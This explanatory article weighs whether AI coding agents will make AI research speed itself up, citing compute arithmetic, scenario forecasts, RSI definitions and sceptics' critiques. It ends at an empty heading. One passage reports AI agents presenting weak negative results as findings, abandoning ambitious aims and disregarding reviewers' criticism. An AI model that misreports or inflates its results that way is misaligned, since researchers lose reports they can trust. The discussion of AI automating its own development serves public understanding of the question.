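# Will AI coding agents make AI progress speed itself up, or will the gains level off?

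## What coding agents have to do with the pace of AI progress

A coding agent is an AI model that works through a software task by itself over many steps. A person gives it a goal, such as finding out why a program keeps crashing, and the agent reads the files, changes the code, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable models, both said in spring 2026 that their own models wrote or co-wrote about 80 per cent of their code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

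Much of that code serves AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of making better AI models, which includes developing ideas, writing code, running experiments, and training and evaluating models. Each generation of models therefore helps to build the next. It is much less clear whether this help makes AI progress speed itself up, speeds it up by a limited amount, or matters less and less as the easy gains run out.

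In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on this question with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. Some observers saw the start of a runaway process, while others saw something closer to programmers' move from machine code to modern languages, which was useful but changed nothing fundamental. Toner and colleagues also warned that new data might not settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

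### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same number of chips if its training text contained fewer near-duplicate pages.

Turning that hunch into software means writing a filter that finds the near-copies, changes to the system that feeds text to the model, scripts that start the training, and tests for all of it. A few years ago an engineer wrote this code by hand, perhaps pasting in a snippet from a chatbot, but now an agent can write most of it.

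Then the experiment has to run. The laboratory trains several small models, some on the old text and some on the filtered text, and compares them. This uses chips that every other team in the company wants too. Researchers call computing power "compute", and the part used to test ideas "experimental compute". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs, which produce the models for release, and the other 90 per cent went into experiments.

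Someone then has to judge the results, because the gain may be noise or may vanish in a larger model. If the filter passes, the company adds it to other accepted changes and eventually commits to a big training run that uses them all. The company's staff often get the new model before the public does. They use it as their coding agent, and it is somewhat better than the last one at writing the software to test the next idea.

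People are still part of this loop. According to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, had described much the same division in June. It reports that Anthropic's model Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to aim for. Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe Claude generously, so it helps that a government body gives a similar account.

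In one of Anthropic's examples of engineering work, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem, and Claude tried one setting after another until it isolated an obscure debugging flag. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days the company would normally have expected.

Models also influence their successors in ways other than writing code. Laboratories use them on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks where a model learns by trial and error. He could not have made nearly as many by himself.

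None of this determines how much faster a whole research cycle goes. If an agent writes the filter in ten minutes instead of two days, the laboratory saves almost two days. The experiment still takes a week to run on the chips, and the researcher still has to decide whether to believe the result.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

If the filter works, the laboratory can reach the same level of ability with less training. Researchers count this kind of gain as algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) is needed to reach a given level of ability. If last year's methods needed 300 units of compute to reach some level and this year's need 100, efficiency has tripled. Training compute itself grows because companies buy more chips and run them for longer. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by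 algorithmic efficiency.

If a laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute and its methods have an efficiency of 1, its effective compute is 100. A year later, the laboratory has four times the compute and methods three times as efficient, so its effective compute is 400 × 3, or 1,200. With the old methods, it would have needed 1,200 units of compute to train a model this good. These growth rates are close to real estimates. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency in their calculations, and they cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010.

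Now let coding agents double the pace of algorithmic progress and change nothing else. Two years of efficiency gains arrive in one, so efficiency rises ninefold, and effective compute rises 36-fold where it used to rise twelvefold. That looks like a tripling of progress. Measured in time it is a good deal less, since the twelvefold gain that used to take twelve months now takes a little over eight. Better algorithms were only part of what drove the growth, and agents that write better training code do not thereby make more chips. (They may earn money that buys chips, but that is a slower loop.)

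The threefold figure is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. It describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Estimates for the whole process of building a model run from 3.5 to 10 times a year. As a simple check, the training time needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

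Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimated that pretraining efficiency had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some improvements seem to help mainly in big training runs. If a laboratory's compute stopped growing, better algorithms might therefore add less to ability than simply multiplying compute by efficiency would suggest.

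### Four possible outcomes

Progress could go four ways from here. The multiples below are invented figures for the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. In the self-sustaining acceleration case, the laboratory's staff and chips stay fixed.

| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | about 23-fold |
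| Steady exponential growth | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 81-fold |
| One-time speed-up | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 648-fold |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 720-fold |

Levelling off means that the rate of progress falls over time. Under steady exponential growth, the yearly multiple stays the same, which already produces enormous change. A one-time speed-up raises the rate of progress, which then holds steady or fades. For example, a laboratory can hand all its coding to agents only once. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps getting faster even if human staff and computing power stop growing.

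In this example, the one-time speed-up is ahead after two years, with an 18-fold gain compared with 12-fold for self-sustaining acceleration. Even after four years the totals are close, so to tell the two apart, an observer would have to check whether the yearly multiple was still rising.

The clause about staff and computing power matters because neither has stood still. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Faster progress under those conditions might come from bigger budgets alone. Steady progress is ambiguous too, because in fields from farming to semiconductors, sustaining a constant rate of improvement has taken ever more research effort. A laboratory could therefore triple its efficiency every year and still have a feedback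 loop that would fade once it stopped hiring and buying chips.

Self-sustaining acceleration is also a weaker claim than an "intelligence explosion", which Cunningham and colleagues use only for abilities that go to infinity in finite time. Acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then run into a bottleneck. They call this a growth spurt and say it would still be notable.

We need a measure of AI ability to tell the outcomes apart, and two are in common use. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length here means the time a human expert needs to do the task. The research group Epoch AI uses results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, to estimate a single score for a model's general ability, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

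"Plateau" can mean that ability stops rising, so that next year's models are no better than this year's, or that ability keeps rising but its growth rate stops increasing. The second case is steady exponential growth, and in the example above it meant that effective compute grew twelvefold every year. Someone who expected runaway progress might well call this a plateau, but a company that buys AI models would still see them improving. Anthropic's scenario for a stalled trend includes both meanings: "the line straightens, then flattens".

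Whether progress looks like a straight line also depends on the scale. ECI scores have risen roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. A straight line on an ECI chart can therefore reflect exponential growth in effective compute. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. If he means linear growth in effective compute, progress is levelling off, because the same amount added each year is a shrinking percentage of the total. If he means linear growth in something like the ECI, effective compute is still growing exponentially, and he would disagree much less with people who expect the present trend to continue.

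### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

Most of the public argument uses the term recursive self-improvement (RSI). The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the term RSI to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2007 of a "seed AI" built to understand and modify itself.

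That idea involved one program rewriting the algorithm it runs on. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen objects that laboratories are now pursuing something different, AI systems that would do research and train new models without modifying themselves. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls the laboratories' approach "easy RSI", in which AI replaces human researchers, and the self-rewriting kind "hard RSI", in which an AI changes its own design and keeps its memories and goals.

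Present-day usage of the term has split again. METR (2026) found that everyone uses it to mean some feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, but that they agree on nothing beyond that. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, apply the term to any such feedback. Favaro and Clark reserve it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and AISI likewise ties it to full automation. Lambert requires faster-than-exponential growth. His conditions in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* are that models can keep improving themselves, that each generation yields bigger gains than the one before, and that the process loses no efficiency.

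In the earlier example of the filter for near-copies, an agent wrote the code, a human approved the result, and the next model came out slightly better. Musk and Karpathy would already count this as RSI. Favaro and Clark would not, because a human chose the problem and judged the answer. Lambert would count it only if the next turn of the loop brought a bigger gain than this one did. So the two companies may agree on the facts even though OpenAI writes of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems and Anthropic writes "We are not there yet".

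Full automation of AI research and self-accelerating progress can each occur without the other. A laboratory could automate all of its research and still see progress slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than its AI researchers improved. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good's "unquestionably". Progress could also accelerate by itself for a time while people still chose every research direction, provided the agents made those people productive enough.

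In his newsletter, Jack Clark used the term in two senses, a "maximalist" one, in which an AI designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the labs' productivity speeds up in a compounding way.

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explained in the METR note why they had stopped using RSI as a technical term. Its competing definitions had caused a lot of confusion, and they wanted to forecast how capable AI systems would become. To do that, they needed to know how strong the feedback is and whether it can sustain acceleration on its own. They thought an acceleration might well start and then fade for lack of data, chips or experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of those limits overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

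## The view that gains compound

The argument that AI progress could keep speeding itself up is sixty years old. I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That better machine could then design one better still. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left this last step implicit.

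Good's argument does not include a rate of progress. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supplied one with a toy model, which Ord retells. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI takes over the research behind the doubling. After the first doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to get that far. Each doubling of chip speed has also taken more research effort than the last, which the model leaves out.

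In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether using thinking to improve thinking brings growing returns. He drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and concluded that an intelligence explosion might last "months or years, or days or seconds". The width of that range suggests that the speed is hard to estimate from this kind of evidence.

The current version of the argument rests on four claims: AI can take over most AI research, more and better research labour produces better models, those models then do more of the research, and the gains from each round more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

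### An automated research staff

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this view. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They expect AI companies to automate AI research before most other work because researchers do it almost entirely on computers, much of it has clear measures of success, and the companies know their own workflows best. Anthropic reports that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues think full automation within a few years is possible enough to take seriously,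 but they do not forecast it.

Chan and colleagues then estimate how large an automated research staff could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that all the chips now serving customers would be used for research instead.

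To judge whether so many researchers would make much better models, Chan and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the reverse, a laboratory whose researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. They expect that its progress would slow dramatically. That seems right, but it shows only that labour matters at today's numbers. A thousandfold increase in researchers would not make progress a thousand times faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to solve some problems in sequence. Proponents accept this and include it in their models as the "stepping on toes" effect.

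For gains to compound, laboratories must also be able to use new models quickly. They can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Most recent versions of the argument therefore concern a "software intelligence explosion", in which the number of chips stays fixed and only algorithms, data and training methods improve. Older technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips ran better chip-design software, for example, but people still did most of the designing. If AI did every research task, each improvement would speed up the whole process.

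### Whether gains outrun the difficulty of new ideas

In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the returns to software research might be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Economists express these returns as a number called r. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

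Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They use the average of these values to work out an example. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

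The example is cautious in that it starts from the present pace and leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers first get to work. But it also assumes that neither computing power nor data limits progress and that r stays constant, and r is very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent range includes values below 1, in one case as low as 0.38. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most of them also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. The data are compatible with both runaway progress and a feedback loop that fades.

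### How many years of progress in one

Davidson returned to the subject with Tom Houlden in August 2025, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They imagine that a company has AI able to replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the company's chips constant and simulate what follows many times over, drawing three uncertain quantities from ranges that they chose:

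| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, median 8 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before fundamental limits | 6 to 16 successive tenfold gains in efficiency |

The simulation gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The simulated year would begin with systems already as good as human researchers. The paper argues against expecting a thirtyfold speed-up without a major change of paradigm, which is a more conservative view than that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 thought it plausible that AI would go from human level to superintelligence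 within days or weeks.

A one-time speed-up could produce the three-year result without any compounding. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. An eightfold speed-up in software, with chips held constant, would therefore make overall progress about four times as fast. A year at that pace would deliver about four years of progress. Ten years of progress in one year is much harder to reach, and on their account it requires both high returns that last and limits more than ten orders of magnitude away.

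Their probabilities also follow from the input ranges they chose. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they have little faith in its specific numbers.

### How quickly the loop can turn

Most of these models leave out how long one trip around the loop takes. Ord includes it and calls it the generation time. For some kinds of improvement, one trip takes months.

Ord proves that progress can reach infinity by a finite date only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. If that time is fixed, progress cannot reach infinity by a finite date, however much each round adds, but it can still grow faster than exponentially. If some measure of ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, a common economic model would imply that it reaches infinity by some date, but Ord shows that it need not.

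He finds it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He thinks AI could plausibly shorten the loop at first, which would accelerate progress. Once the loop reached its minimum length, progress would continue at a steady exponential rate, much faster than before, until it neared some ceiling and leveled off. To an observer who arrived after the acceleration, it would look like a one-time speed-up, though perhaps a huge one.

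Ord also notes that several of these models track computing efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run. He calls this a labour explosion, because the individual researchers need not become more intelligent. A laboratory might run vast numbers of them and still make little headway on problems whose answers are hard to check. However, he treats the models as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

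### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of compounding gains is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, coding agents are unreliable in 2025, and coding automation takes hold in early 2026. At the start of 2027, AI carries out research tasks under human direction, and during that year it begins to run open-ended research programmes by itself. According to the summary in *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, superintelligence arrives by December 2027, about nine months after AI matches human coders. That would put the coding milestone at around March 2027.

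The five authors never reached a consensus on the dates. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

Their expectations have since moved in both directions. They now forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which they define as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and the August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. On 10 November the group titled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to its list of posts.

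The AI Futures Project's August update shows how forecasters arrive at such a date. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made software engineers at leading companies twice as fast, that the part of this multiple above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. Two other methods, using company revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down.

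In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. The group calculated that at 75 per cent of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. An outside scorecard from April, *AI 2027 Tracker*, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind, with the rest emerging or not yet testable.

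The authors thought their early-2026 chapter on coding automation was very accurate. They had also predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the American leader, and the measured gap was about seven months. Their predictions about politics and security were less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies were not as well protected against hackers as the scenario had predicted.

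Uplift, the measure closest to the feedback loop, lagged far behind most of the others. One of the graders wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts that uplift's low score came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping to begin with. Revenue ran ahead of the forecast. So the scenario has predicted how capable and lucrative coding agents would become fairly well, but how much they would speed up research much less well. It predicted the steepest acceleration for 2027, which nobody can grade yet.

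### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models become very good at coding and then gradually take over research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, so many of these researchers took recursive improvement seriously without expecting it to be explosive.

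The researchers divided largely by employer. Most of those at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers said they had watched from the inside as earlier objections turned out wrong. Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. Several people mentioned that academics who believe in automated AI research tend to leave for the companies, which would produce a split even if working there changed nobody's mind.

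The numbers are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers on self-improvement or personal contacts, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also predate the past year's progress in coding agents.

### Where proponents have doubts

Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can generate plenty of both. These views raise doubt about whether AI can take over most of the work, and there is some newer evidence on that question. The August update from the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste,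 the skill of choosing promising experiments. However, the tasks had verifiable answers, and judgement matters most where answers are slow to come or hard to check.

Chan and colleagues are least certain about what might slow the loop once AI does the research. They have no empirical data on which tasks will resist automation, and no direct evidence on how much training runs of three months or more would slow progress. Their case would be weakened most by a finding that the compute for useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. In that case, the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is not possible. To narrow the uncertainty about r, they want companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

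Davidson and Houlden are most uncertain about how much further software can improve. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and any estimate of gains beyond that is partly guesswork.

Field and colleagues asked participants what would change their minds. One doctoral student, who doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, would be impressed by an AI that proposed a new approach to post-training and showed that it worked on a model of about 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging ideas in fields whose papers they had not trained on. Another participant, at a nonprofit, wanted a direct measurement of how much faster AI makes researchers at the leading companies, and suggested a tenfold speed-up as the threshold.

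Kokotajlo tests the scenario by checking whether events are "roughly on track" or heading somewhere else entirely. So far, the group has responded to slower progress by changing its dates and keeping the overall story. That story would be harder to defend if a company automated its coding and its models then improved no faster than before.

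## The view that gains level off, or speed up only once

Most people who reject an intelligence explosion agree that AI helps to build AI. The AI researcher François Chollet calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview excerpt from AI Podcast Clips. Nathan Lambert expects models to become central to building their successors. Both think the feedback is too weak to keep progress accelerating. The writer Eryk Salvaggio doubts the feedback itself, because he does not think a model left alone with its own output would improve in the ways that matter. Anthropic expects a large speed-up, limited by whatever work people still have to do.

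### Chollet on surroundings and friction

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, objects that I. J. Good's argument treats intelligence as a property of a brain alone. He thinks intelligence arises from a brain, a body and an environment together, so improving the brain achieves little unless the body and environment improve too. He writes that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he adds that many people may be as gifted as Einstein but remain unknown because they never met the right problem at the right time.

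Chollet concludes that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in AI research. If so, a laboratory that ran many brilliant AI researchers on its servers would not get much further than it does now. This contradicts the compounding view, in which more and better research labour produces better models.

He also argues that progress creates its own friction. A device that measured its acceleration and used its engine to accelerate further in proportion would, in theory, keep speeding up without limit. In practice, air resistance would hold it to some top speed, and without air, another limit would take over. Chollet thinks science works the same way. Science produced computers and the internet, which made scientists faster, so it already improves itself. Yet it consumes exponentially growing resources and, by his estimate, delivers only linear progress. He cites work by Michael Nielsen,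 who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries over the past century or so and found no upward trend. Later researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, more colleagues to coordinate with and more expensive experiments to run.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He agrees that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but says this doesn't mean that it needs a lot or that getting it takes long. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, went from nothing to far beyond the best humans in three days. He also disputes the essay's claim that brains are not a bottleneck, asking the reader to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to run their experiments on computers. Progress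 might then be only 50 times faster instead of 1,000, but he cannot see how it would stay the same.

The number 50 is a guess, but the thought experiment still refutes the claim that brains do not matter. AlphaGo Zero is weaker support for Yudkowsky's argument. A game of Go takes very little compute to simulate and always ends with a clear winner, while an AI research experiment can occupy expensive chips for a week and produce a result that people dispute. A narrower version of Chollet's point about the environment therefore holds. Artificial researchers would still need experiments, and perhaps data from the outside world, and working faster would not by itself speed up either.

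Yudkowsky largely agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames bureaucracy, and concedes that physics may be running out of things to discover. His counterexample is the world economy, which also builds on its own output and has grown exponentially because people kept finding ways around bottlenecks. Part of this disagreement is about which scale to measure progress on, as it was with the ECI. Experts might rate each decade's discoveries as equally significant while the power of the resulting technology keeps doubling.

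Chollet himself suggests another reason for the flat record. He thinks people invest just enough in science to keep progress at the pace they have come to expect. If he is right, the record reflects funders' choices as well as the difficulty of discovery.

Science also differs from an automated laboratory because a discovery in physics does not produce more physicists, who have to be trained and paid. A more efficient AI model lets the same chips run more AI researchers at once. Chollet's friction could still outweigh this advantage, but the history of science cannot settle whether it would, because science has never been able to add researchers this way. Chollet himself calls his argument an intuition, "not like a mathematical proof".

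In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the arguments that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until it breaks the continuity of human history. He leaves aside whether there is a ceiling. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he faults the philosopher David Chalmers for conflating intelligence with the ability to design machines. He also finds that many of Nick Bostrom's examples describe what rapid improvement would look like without giving evidence that it will happen. The distinction between design ability and intelligence applies to coding agents too, because a model can get much better at writing training software without its successor getting better at everything else. Proponents have since tried to measure the returns to AI research. This answers Thorstad better than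 another scenario would, but their estimates remain very uncertain.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan class AI as "normal", like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy as those technologies did, over a roughly similar timescale. They see many limits on how quickly a new AI capability can affect the economy, since companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. Derek Thompson, a journalist who admires the essay but questions its conclusion, cites Chollet's observation that AI still cannot do a single job from 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

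Most of this argument concerns the world outside the laboratory. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on Substack, distinguishes how fast models improve from how fast society changes as a result, which people often conflate. AI research could speed itself up while hospitals and law firms took decades to adapt. Anthropic agrees that the pace most people feel will depend on such bottlenecks, since even a more intelligent machine would need decades to observe a drug's effects over decades. Slow adoption affects AI research only if that research needs something from outside the laboratory, such as revenue to buy chips or data from real use.

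Data could well be such a need. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how optimists expect AI to progress. They expect it to automate software research first, because that is where it can most easily generate its own training data. It would then learn other fields mainly from synthetic data, with only a little human data or real-world use to check the results. If those fields turn out to need a lot of real-world data, AI's progress in software research could accelerate while it still learned everything else only as fast as ordinary business produced the data.

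The AI Futures Project answered Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and the loop to make it so capable that today's estimates of what AI cannot do no longer apply. A powerful enough AI might find ways around many of the speed limits, but this reply assumes the loop that sceptics doubt. It can therefore persuade only someone who already thinks AI will be able to do AI research.

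Kapoor and Narayanan have since tested that assumption with a larger group. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for chips and full access to the web. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

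The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed research directions close to those the human authors had chosen, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent, even though the instructions encouraged them to use it. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

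This is direct evidence against the claim that AI can already take over most AI research, but there is little of it. Two projects cannot represent a whole field, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and, for the project whose original paper is now public, the agent's work. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

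The normal-technology side has conceded a good deal on engineering. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that student operating systems are easy to find online, and that Google had not released the code. They still counted the experiment as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They doubt whether this ability extends to research where nobody can specify success in advance.

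Anthropic replies that judgement may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It picked out 129 moments in its researchers' recorded work with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It then asked various models what they would have done next, and a separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 per cent. However, Anthropic had selected moments where the human did badly. On 127 others where the human's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent. Judgement therefore seems to be improving, but these models were still far from matching researchers at their best.

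### Salvaggio on closed loops

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (17 November 2026), Salvaggio argues that recent gains are weak evidence of a model's ability to improve itself. He writes that much of the progress in coding and mathematics comes from a training method that rewards a model when a program can verify its answer. Code suits this method well. He does not dispute the gains, but says they do not show that models are getting better at the other things self-improvement would require.

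He then compares a self-improving system to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes a howl. Agents are copies of the same trained model, so a thousand of them may bring much less variety than a thousand people, and he expects them to converge on the same few ideas. He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every automated loop needs some signal to replace human judgement, and in his view models cannot yet produce equally good signals for every part of the process. Salvaggio sees the failed papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues as an example of this feedback, with agents repeating themselves.

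The comparison fits a model that trains on its own unchecked writing better than it fits a laboratory. When a laboratory tests an agent's filter for near-duplicate pages, the result does not depend on the agent's opinion of the filter. AlphaGo Zero also learned only from its own games, and it improved because the rules of Go determined who had won. Proponents can therefore reply that experiments correct AI research, and that much of this research has a usable measure of success.

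The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also doesn't quite support Salvaggio's diagnosis, because the agents in it did get useful criticism. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. Their poor use of feedback is a real weakness, but better training might fix it more easily than a lack of feedback.

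Salvaggio is also wary of the evidence for acceleration. He notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's November report on how much AI had sped up its progress, that the company redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and that a stock-market listing was days away. These are reasons to read the report with care, but we can't tell from them whether it overstates or understates the speedup.

### Gains that leak away

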